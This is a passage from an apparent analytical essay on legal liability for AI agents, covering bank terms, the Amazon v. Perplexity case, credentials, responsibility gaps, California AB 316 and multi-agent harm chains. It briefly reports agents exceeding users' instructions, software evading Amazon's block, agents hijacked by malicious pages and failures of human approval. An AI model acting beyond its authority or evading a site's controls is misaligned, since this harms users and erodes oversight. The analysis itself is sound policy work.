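Hindustan Times' *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (November 2026) reported that the three banks had warned customers they could be liable for their AI agents' mistakes. JPMorgan Chase's general website terms largely support this. A version of its *Terms of use* from before the bank's crackdown on outside agents that autumn made customers responsible for errors when an agent misinterprets their instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". That wording would cover the $900 ticket if the user had paid from a Chase account.

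However, the same terms preserve the bank's obligations to clients under applicable law, and the customer's other agreements with the bank take precedence over them. JPMorgan Chase's *Deposit Account Agreement* (2026) has separate provisions on errors in electronic transfers and on customers' rights and liabilities. Federal law also invalidates any agreement in which a consumer waives her rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E. The clause can therefore leave a customer with the cost of an agent's honest mistake, as Regulation E probably would anyway, but it can't make her pay for a transfer that the regulation treats as unauthorised. *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026) reports that banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or someone hacks it. The law doesn't clearly allow banks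 to leave customers with losses from hacking.

Wells Fargo has the most detailed clause. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a new section of the bank's online agreement, in force since 24 November, under which an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The clause makes the tool view a contract term. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), relaying a Wired report, adds that the bank accepts no duty to check whether an instruction falls within the limits the customer set. The customer is liable even if the agent exceeds those limits, except where consumer-protection statutes provide otherwise.

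Banks are extending to software a rule they have long applied to relatives and employees. A Citibank card agreement already makes cardholders liable for purchases by people they allow to use the account, "even if you did not intend to be responsible". Citibank's terms for wire transfers treat a request made with the customer's login as authorised. But a customer can judge a relative's reliability, or sue an employee, much more easily than she can assess or sue an AI agent.

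Software suppliers also often shift losses to customers. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* cites Splunk, a data-analysis company that disclaims the risks of its agentic AI except in cases of gross negligence, defects or misconduct. Docker, which makes tools for programmers, requires customers to cover its costs if someone sues over harm from its AI features. A customer whose bank and agent supplier both use such terms may have no one to claim losses from.

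Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, wants AI developers to bear losses from faulty transactions, The Korea Daily reports. That would benefit his bank, but developers and deployers can reduce errors and customers mostly can't. Albu (2026) writes in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Bank of America is limiting agents' access while it works out who is ultimately liable for the payments they authorise. American officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise agents and who pays when something goes wrong.

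Nobody has shown how often agents overspend or misdirect money. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) repeats an Axios report that some agents operating in customers' accounts appeared to exceed their instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

### Whether agency law fits software

The best argument for applying agency law to AI agents is that it already deals with incomplete instructions. Nobody who asks an assistant to book a flight lists every unacceptable airport and departure time, and courts have long experience of deciding what the assistant should have understood. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Mark Riedl and Deven Desai (2025) compare the assistant's implied authority to fill such gaps with the engineering problem of making an AI system do what its user wants when the stated goal leaves things out.

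They also point out that computer scientists have given less attention to loyalty. A supplier that earns commission from one airline could steer its customers' agents towards that airline's more expensive fares. This problem is hard to address under the tool view, which treats a tool as serving only the person who uses it. A duty of loyalty would forbid the supplier to take the commission without the customer's consent.

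Critics object that software can't owe a duty. It can't agree to act for someone, as the Restatement requires, and no court can order it to hand over a secret profit. One reply is that the power to bind a principal doesn't always come with duties. Under section 184 of the Indian Contract Act, a child can act as an agent and bind the principal to outsiders, although the child is not responsible to the principal. Many legal systems have similar rules. But this reply helps only the outsider who wants the contract enforced, and the user with the $900 ticket still has nobody to sue. The Indian rule also applies only to persons, and software is not a person.

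An AI agent's lack of assets is also less of a problem for outsiders than it seems. An airline collects the fare from the passenger and hardly ever needs to know whether the assistant who booked the ticket could have paid. Human agents often can't afford to repay a large loss either, which is one reason employers buy insurance. The problem again falls on the user, whose claim against the agent is worth nothing.

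The objection about sanctions is harder to answer. Human agents behave partly because they want to keep their jobs, licences and reputations. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the usual ways of managing agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may work poorly on systems that make decisions at great speed and scale and in ways people can't interpret. Developers can train a model to respect limits, but it then complies because of that training, not because it fears a lawsuit.

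A more promising reply is to treat the company that runs the AI agent as the user's legal agent, and the software as that company's tool. *Mobley* takes this approach in employment law. The company can owe duties of loyalty and care, has money to pay damages, and can be deterred by the threat of a judgment. The user could claim his loss on the ticket from the company without the software needing a legal status of its own.

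Suppliers would answer that they sell a service and never agreed to act for each customer, especially not on instructions they haven't seen, and their terms usually say so. Courts deciding whether an agency exists look at how the parties dealt with each other, so a disclaimer isn't conclusive, but it may narrow the duties a customer can enforce. *Mobley* is also a limited precedent, because the employment statutes at issue expressly mention agents.

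The case for treating a supplier as an agent is strongest when the supplier runs the system on its own computers, chooses between sellers and earns money from the purchases. It is weakest when the user downloads an open model and runs it at home, because nobody else is then acting for him. The tool view describes his position accurately, so he would bear the loss on the $900 ticket himself.

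## Whether websites must admit agents, and how agents identify themselves

A website's owner can avoid disputes over agents' mistaken purchases by keeping agents out. But customers who are allowed to use the site may feel entitled to send an agent in their place. Amazon and Perplexity, an AI start-up, have been in court over this since November 2025. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the central legal question as one of first impression, meaning that the court had no earlier ruling to follow.

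### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. The Assistant works inside the user's Amazon account and can make purchases there.

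Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive both before and after the launch that his company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Its main complaint was that Comet hid what it was doing. Browsers identify themselves to websites with a line of text called a user-agent string. Comet's gave no sign that the user had switched on an agent, so Amazon could not use the string to block it. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity evaded it with an update within 24 hours.

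Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) accused Perplexity of breaking two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart. Amazon sued under both a few days later. To win under the federal Act, a company must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon counted the hours its staff spent detecting and blocking Perplexity's Comet browser towards this loss. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argued that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick".

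Perplexity described its product differently in public and in court. In a blog post reprinted in TipRanks' *Perplexity says will not be intimidated by Amazon*, the company said software was "becoming labor: an assistant, an employee, an agent". Its lawyers told the judges that the Assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent of its own, much like a browser that fills in a delivery address. Both descriptions support the defence that the customer is the one shopping. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that Perplexity also said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival that threatened its advertising and upselling.

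Amazon initially won, when Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026 that barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems until trial. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had its users' permission to send messages through Facebook but continued after Facebook told it to stop. On that reasoning, a customer's permission can't replace Amazon's. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Chesney also refused to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to cover Perplexity's possible losses. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026) called her decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to agents, though she had indicated that the case was close.

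The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the injunction and then cancelled it on 4 August. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) reasoned that the federal Act applies to a person who gains entry to a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly, so the user was the person who gained entry. Amazon had argued that Perplexity directed the agent and so could not shift responsibility to its users. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to an arsonist who blames the postman for delivering a mail bomb. Smith replied that sending instructions was not in itself entry, and worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain entry.

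Smith limited the ruling to the facts before the court. He left open whether other evidence might show that Perplexity controls the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so the ruling gives nobody a right to send an agent to Amazon. The ruling may also depend on where the software runs. If an agent operated a browser on its provider's servers, those servers would contact Amazon directly, and a court could treat the provider as the one gaining access, even though the customer would notice no difference.

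Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The complaint also accuses Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If that statement concerns how Comet reaches Amazon's store, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

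Amazon began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before it filed the amended complaint, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents too. As of early December 2026, the case against Perplexity is back in the trial court, and the contract claims are undecided. Amazon's conditions of use bind the customers who accept them, so a claim against Perplexity may need something more, such as proof that Perplexity induced customers to break them.

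### The argument for a right to delegate

Even if the law lets a site refuse agents, legislators could change it. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue for restricting the power to refuse. They reason that a user with an account is already entitled to search, compare and buy, and that an agent she authorises only exercises her entitlement, much as someone with a power of attorney can sell a house for its owner. Refusing the agent therefore limits the user. Because she loses time and choice as a result, they conclude that there should be "a strong presumption" against blocking.

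A platform can answer that the user's right to use its service comes from a contract, and that if the contract allows only manual use, she never had a right to send an agent. This is probably correct under current American law. But it doesn't settle whether the law should enforce such a term, and legislators often override standard terms that customers can't negotiate. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, therefore treat control over automated use as something the law has yet to allocate, and ask which allocation would have the best effects.

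People also have to do some things themselves. A student can't send a substitute to an exam, and members of a dating site may reasonably expect to talk to one another. But people can have someone else buy their printer ink, so this objection limits the argument without defeating it in Amazon's case.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the agent only exercises the user's entitlement. An agent can act faster and on a larger scale than any customer could. Pattison and colleagues accept this but reply that a provider can limit its agent to what the user could do herself. The provider may also have its own purposes. Comet sent pictures of customers' account pages to Perplexity, and a company that kept such data to build its own business would be using the customer's access for itself. The argument therefore works only for agents that stay within the user's rights and serve the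 user.

### Security, fraud, advertising and consent

Amazon objects on security grounds that customers hand agents control of accounts that hold their addresses and payment details. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store login details, while Meta says the agent has "no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods". In the Perplexity case, Smith found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak, because only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site and that site was not Amazon. The danger is still real, since a thief who hijacks an agent inside a logged-in account may be able to do whatever the customer can. But this is a better reason to limit what an agent can do in an account than to ban it.

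Automated visits can also burden a site's computers. Pattison and colleagues cite a case from 2000 in which a court stopped a company whose program generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. An agent that shops for one person adds far less traffic, but millions of such agents together might add a similar amount.

Fraud is a harder problem because sites detect stolen accounts partly from unusual behaviour, and Zhang and Xu accept that automated use can weaken those signals. Agents that imitate human scrolling and mouse movements make detection harder still. Amazon reasonably wants agents to identify themselves, but a provider has little reason to identify its agent if the site will then block it. A duty to identify agents is therefore likely to work only if providers that comply get something in return.

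The advertising objection is that agents deprive sites of the money they earn from human attention. Amazon presents this as a matter of quality, saying that agents bypass its personalised recommendations and may miss the best price or delivery option. Smith found the evidence of this harm weak and the harm rather abstract, so it did not count in favour of an injunction. Customers have no duty to look at advertisements, and Amazon still makes the sale. A free news site funded by advertising could earn nothing from an agent's visit, so it has a better case for refusing agents or charging them.

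Amazon also says that it never agreed to take part. Its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson, whom Constantin quotes, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should respect a restaurant's decision not to join. The comparison is imperfect because a delivery app finds customers for a restaurant and takes their orders, whereas a Comet user already has an Amazon account. Consent matters more on a social network, because an agent that reads one member's messages also reads what her friends wrote, and those friends haven't authorised it.

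### How a site can check an agent's authority

Authenticated delegation lets a site confirm that a particular user authorised a particular agent to do particular things. Suppose a customer wants an agent to buy printer ink for no more than $60 by Friday.

1. The customer logs in to the shop, or to a separate identity service that the shop trusts, and approves the request. She doesn't give the agent her password.
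2. The shop or identity service issues a credential, a small digital file that names the customer, the agent, the permitted action, the $60 limit and the expiry date. It signs the file cryptographically, so that any later alteration is detectable.
3. The agent presents the credential with its order. It also signs the order with its own secret key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.
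4. The shop checks both signatures, the expiry date and whether the customer has withdrawn her permission. It then compares the order with the limits and rejects one for $85.
5. The shop records the credential, the order and its decision, so that both sides can later reconstruct what happened.

A user-agent string offers none of this, because anyone can change it. Much of the technology for identifying agents already exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists several tools that are maturing quickly, including the latest version of OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an app to an account without giving the app their password.

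A valid credential is good evidence that someone in control of the customer's account approved this agent for this purpose. It could also have prevented the purchase of the $900 airline ticket on a $500 budget, because the airline's software would have received the limit.

But the credential can't show that the customer understood what she approved, or that no thief had taken over her account. An agent that buys the wrong ink for $55 passes every check, as does one hijacked by a malicious web page if it stays within the limits. Blycha and colleagues add that current protocols can't establish who is legally responsible for an agent or whether anyone gave it legally valid authority. A log helps a court answer those questions but doesn't settle them.

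### Proposals for certified agents and duties on platforms

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation, under which a platform must admit agents that meet a verifiable safety standard and may refuse the rest. They support it with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform, each of which invests before bargaining over the gains. If the platform can exclude agents at will, it can wait until the other two have adapted their tools to its site and then demand a share of the gains. Users and providers expect this problem, which economists call hold-up, so they invest too little. If users control access instead, the threat disappears, but the provider bears only part of the harm its agent causes and so spends too little on safety. Certification gives the provider an incentive to meet the standard, because meeting it secures access.

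Their simulations show less waste under certification than under either alternative, but the numbers are illustrative and don't estimate the effects on any real platform. In the model, the best rule favours platforms where the privacy of social connections or harm to outsiders matters most, and favours users where most of the value comes from the users' own efforts and the agent's abilities.

Pattison and colleagues rely on three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction. The two proposals divide the duties as follows.

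| Party | Zhang and Xu | Pattison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | Meet standards for security, audit records, request rates and minimal use of data | Have the agent identify its purpose and the person who authorised it |
| Platform | Admit certified agents, with a right to refuse others | Disclose how it treats agents, and restrict them only to prevent concrete harm, by the mildest means available |
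| Account holder | Authorise the agent explicitly, within her own account rights, and be able to revoke its access | Delegate only access that she already has |

Under either scheme, Amazon could not refuse Comet merely because it is automated, and Perplexity could not disguise it. Certified delegation requires an agent provider to pass a test first, whereas the three principles put more of the burden on the platform to show harm. Certification is more predictable, but it could favour large companies that can afford the tests. It also fits poorly with an open model that someone runs at home, because there may be no provider to get it certified.

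Blycha and colleagues go further and propose registering AI systems, tying each one to an identified person or company, and checking the system's actions against machine-readable legal terms as they happen. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. Credentials leave it unclear who is responsible, which a register would address, but an institution would have to run it. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question.

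### The privacy cost of naming the user

When an agent buys something on Amazon, a credential with the customer's name reveals little new, because Amazon already has her name and address. The loss of privacy is much greater on sites that people now visit without logging in. If every agent had to carry its user's name, a person could not send one to compare clinics or read about bankruptcy without telling each site who she was. Sites could combine their records, and a central register would attract hackers and police requests.

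Journalists and researchers have particular reason to worry about Amazon's reading of the hacking laws. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union that warned this reading would discourage work in the public interest. A rule requiring every automated tool to name its user could have a similar effect, since a reporter investigating a platform would have to identify herself to it.

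Agents also expose users' data to the companies that run them. EFF, which supported Perplexity in the appeal, acknowledged in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the Assistant may send relevant browsing history to the company's servers. A class action followed in November over whether Comet's setting for access to that history works, as Chen reports in *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* (2026).

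However, a credential need not carry a name. An identity service could confirm that a real account holder authorised the agent, give each site a different code for her, and reveal her identity only under a court order. Sites could then block a misbehaving agent, and a victim could still trace its user. But the identity service would know which sites she had sent agents to unless its designers prevented that. She would also have to trust it to resist improper demands for her name.

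## Accountability when no single party controlled the outcome

Even when a website can trace an agent to its user, that user may have had no way to prevent the harm the agent caused. The same may be true of the company that built the agent and the company that trained its model. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can be responsible for some such harms. Others think several people are responsible, and the hard part is working out who should answer for what.

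### The responsibility-gap argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which predates today's language models by more than a decade.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between different actions.
2. Learning machines behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict or control.
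3. It is therefore unjust to hold the makers or operators responsible for that behaviour.
4. No other person had control either, so nobody is responsible.

The first premise is widely accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act.

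The operating manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias argues that this division fails for machines that learn, because a manual cannot describe behaviour the machine has not yet learned. He imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that she misses a valuable meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but it could not have predicted that wait.

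He describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line can find and correct any error, but someone who trains a neural network can only test it from the outside. If the system keeps learning by trial and error while in use, its maker has to allow some errors, because the system learns from them. An agent that acts far from its maker may do damage before the maker hears of it.

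Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and that people won't give the machines up.

### Whether anyone can foresee what an agent will do

Matthias's lift keeps learning after it is sold, but most current agents run on a model whose parameters stay fixed while they work, so a developer can test the same model it releases. An agent's behaviour still depends on what it reads, which tools it has and what it has stored from earlier tasks. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish the goal, which the user still chooses, from the means, which the agent chooses. They also point out that users may never hear of failures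 the developer already knows about.

So the second premise is largely true of particular acts but much less true of kinds of error. Matthias anticipates this objection in a footnote, where he says that a statistic about how well most lifts perform does not guarantee against errors and therefore does not help assign responsibility. This reply is the weakest step in his argument. A hospital may know that a drug harms one patient in a thousand without knowing which patient. It can still decide whether to prescribe the drug, what to tell patients and how to monitor them, and people rightly hold it responsible for those decisions.

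*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's reasoning to AI agents. It concludes that an agent may commit a crime for which no one is responsible, because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control of the agent. But complete control is too high a standard for responsibility. An owner who lets a dangerous dog off the lead is still responsible if it bites someone, even though nobody has complete control of a dog.

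### Releasing an unpredictable system as a controlled act

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that there are no responsibility gaps, which they define as cases in which an artificial agent does something for which blame is fitting, yet no human can be blamed. If everyone took proper care, they argue, the harm was an accident and blame isn't fitting. If someone didn't, that person is indirectly to blame, like a drunk who could not control himself at the time but could have stayed sober. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) had earlier listed designers, software developers, manufacturers and regulators among those who might bear such blame.

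For an AI agent, the earlier choices include releasing it, connecting it to a payment card and letting it act without approval. Matthias partly concedes the point when he says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but the distinction makes little difference to the person who was harmed.

The comparison with the drunk is limited, though, because everyone knows what drinking can lead to, whereas a developer may release an agent with no reason to expect a certain kind of harm. Reed and colleagues observe that the law doesn't hold people responsible for everything their tools or human agents do. Responsibility depends on what they could foresee and what precautions they took. A developer that tested an agent thoroughly, warned its customers and had good reason to think the benefits outweighed the risks may have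 made a defensible choice, even if someone was later hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call this an accident, while Matthias would call it a responsibility gap. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether an injury with nobody to blame is a moral problem or bad luck.

In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People sometimes face choices in which every option wrongs somebody, such as which patient gets the last ventilator, and a machine could spare them the burden of deciding. This argument supports accepting gaps in a few terrible situations, but not when a company automates customer service to save money.

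### Duties that come with a role

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener instead rejects the first premise. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an explanation, an acknowledgement of his part and an assurance that he took care. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. It arises whenever a person causes a harm she had an obligation to guard against, even if she could not have foreseen the particular accident.

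In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol writes software that speeds up a self-driving car when the road looks clear, but the software occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must both answer for the crash, as must any tester or regulator who contributed. He therefore sees an abundance of responsibility in such cases, and does not think contributors are excused because there are more of them.

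This reply establishes less than many victims want. A person can have to answer for a harm without deserving blame for it, and Kiener separates answering from any legal duty to pay. Some philosophers also deny that the lorry driver is answerable for the death, because it did not reflect any judgement of his. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument. Ordinary opinion may support him, since *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and agents, cites evidence that laypeople spread responsibility across the humans and machines involved.

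Kiener's view is persuasive when accountability means a duty to explain, and some institutions already use roles in a similar way. British financial regulation, for example, makes named senior managers answerable for parts of a bank's business. But a role can create this duty only if somebody assigns it before the harm occurs, and most companies that build or use agents have nobody whose recognised job is to answer for what another company's agent does.

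### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

The problem of many hands, which is older than Matthias's responsibility gap, arises when so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to say who was responsible for what, although several may have been careless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's classic example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims about reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. Better evidence can help in such cases because there are faults to find, but no amount of evidence would identify a culprit in a true responsibility gap.

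When the causes of a failure are hard to separate, people often blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the human operator absorbs the blame for a system she could barely control, which protects the system's reputation.

After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, newspapers blamed human error. Operators had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, and managers had ignored a troublesome filter for weeks. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Investigators later reported that the software had failed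 to recognise the pedestrian and that Uber's self-driving mode disabled the automatic braking that Volvo had built into the car. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Video showed the driver looking down before the crash, so she was partly at fault, but Elish argues that she was blamed out of proportion to her control. Elish's few cases concern public perception more than law, and they show how this happens but not how often. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, in which the manufacturer took the blame because the story reached the press only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software. Early access to technical records may therefore be an operator's best protection, and with AI agents the person who most needs that access will often be the employee who clicked "approve".

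### California's AB 316

California has barred one version of the responsibility-gap argument by statute. LegiScan's *CA AB316* records that the state Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0 in September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has prevented defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section's definition of AI, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces, is broad enough to cover simple systems as well as agents.

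Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The section gives victims no new right to sue. A person who sues for negligence must still show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the harm.

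The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* also preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and lets a defendant show that somebody else was partly at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available.

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in a Californian court over the July attack, OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own, but it could still argue that the organised attack was unforeseeable. The statute bars Matthias's conclusion as a defence, though a defendant can still use his premise about foresight as evidence. Courts will have to separate the claim that nobody told the agents to do something, which is no longer an excuse, from the claim that no reasonable test would have revealed that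 they might do it, which may still be a valid one.

The ban also covers users. A shopkeeper whose agent defames a customer can't blame the software. He can try to show that its developer was partly at fault, but the developer probably has most of the evidence he needs.

### A harm that passes through three companies' agents

Anita Srinivasan, then a master's student in law at Berkeley, argued in a 2026 article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website that AB 316 and similar rules assume a single agent with an identifiable developer. Newer systems often use a coordinating agent that splits a task among specialist agents from other companies. If Company X's agent calls Company Y's, which calls Company Z's, the harm may come from how the agents interact.

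In a hypothetical case, an office manager asks X's agent to order lunch for a meeting and mentions that one guest has a peanut allergy. X's agent hires a catering agent from Y and tells it that the guest has a nut allergy. Y's agent chooses a noodle dish and asks Z's ingredient-checking agent whether the sauce contains tree nuts. Z's agent correctly answers that it doesn't, but the sauce contains a lot of peanuts, which are legumes. X's agent shows the manager a menu marked "nut-free", she approves it, and the guest ends up in hospital.

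His colleagues will probably blame the manager first. The following records would give a fairer picture.

| Record | What it would show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | She specified peanuts | The manager and X |
| X's message to Y | "Peanut" had become "nut" | X and Y |
| Y's question and Z's answer | Y asked only about tree nuts | Y and Z |
| The approval screen | The manager saw "nut-free" but no list of ingredients | X |
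| Each agent's version and standing instructions | Whether a company's own settings made the error likely | Each company, for its own agent |
| Test results and earlier complaints | Whether a company should have expected the error | Each company, and the developers of the underlying models |

The guest has none of these. A lawsuit can force companies to hand over records, but only if he can identify the companies and they have kept the records. Srinivasan warns that a deployer may not know which other agents acted on its behalf. If X's log stops where Y's agent took over, perhaps nobody will discover the question about tree nuts.

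An agent's messages and actions are better evidence than its account of its reasons. Reed and colleagues caution that a language model can produce a plausible explanation that may have no connection with how it reached its decision.

Srinivasan finds that the usual legal doctrines fit such a chain badly. The rules on component parts assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, but X's agent chose Y's agent during the task. An employer's responsibility for its workers depends on somebody having authorised the work. Courts can divide fault between several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed. The lack of that evidence is the most serious of the three problems. The other two seem smaller than she suggests, because X chose to build an agent that hires others without asking, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks rely on the same kind of earlier act within a party's control.

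She also objects that AB 316 doesn't specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. The law's wording appears to deny it to any defendant that developed, modified or used the AI, which could include all three. A harder question is whether X "used" Y's agent if nobody at X knew about it. Even without the defence, each company could still argue that the other two were at fault.

Srinivasan proposes three changes.

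- Regulators should require a record of every handoff between agents, including the instructions, the output and the developer of the agent that acted.
- Each agent should have a verifiable identity that links it to its developer, much like the credentials that websites could demand.
- Legislators should decide how liability is divided, perhaps by presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it proves otherwise.

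That presumption would work well for the lunch order, because X dealt with the manager, let its agent subcontract and could have refused to hire agents that keep no records. The presumption would be harsher on a small developer whose agent depends on one from a much larger company. Compulsory records would also reduce privacy, since three companies would hold information about the guest's health. The technology is less of an obstacle, because the open-source project OpenTelemetry has published common formats for recording what agents do.

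*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also finds that responsibility is hard to assign when agents trigger one another's actions. It reports that people tend to treat an agent's owner as responsible, but that agents don't reliably behave as if they answer to that owner.

### What the developers of 30 agents disclose

Some of the evidence about an agent could be public before anything goes wrong. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents to find out how much of that evidence was public on 31 December 2025. It selected them from 95 candidates, keeping those that could pursue fairly open goals with limited supervision, were available to the public and had many users or a prominent developer. The 30 are 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

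The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, from public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. A second person checked every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them offered substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 227 fields. The gaps were concentrated in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty. The share was 44% for chat products, 60% for browser agents and 66% for business platforms. Business platforms are also where a harm is most likely to involve several companies, since one firm supplies the model, another provides the platform and a third designs the agent. Staufer and colleagues describe agents built on HubSpot's platform as a joint product in which neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully see the other's contribution.

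Only four of the 30 products had safety reports about the agent itself rather than the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30, yet nine agents had published scores on tests of ability. A report on the model alone would help little in the peanut case, because the error arose in the messages between agents.

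Ten agents gave users a detailed trace of their actions, and six gave a summary of their reasoning. Twelve either offered no way to monitor usage or only notified users when they reached a limit. For many of the business platforms, the public documents did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

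A company with an empty field may still test its agents and keep full logs without publishing either. The researchers read only English and Chinese documents and ran no tests of their own, and some products have changed in the past year. But an office manager choosing an agent has only the public documents to go on, and for most of these products, those documents don't include safety test results.

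## Human oversight: what it requires and whether it works

The office manager in the lunch example approved the menu, but the screen left out what she needed to know, so her approval did not protect her guest. Many rules and company policies for AI agents rely on a person in her position to catch mistakes. When Anthropic tested more than a thousand people in a similar position, most missed a dangerous request.

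### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

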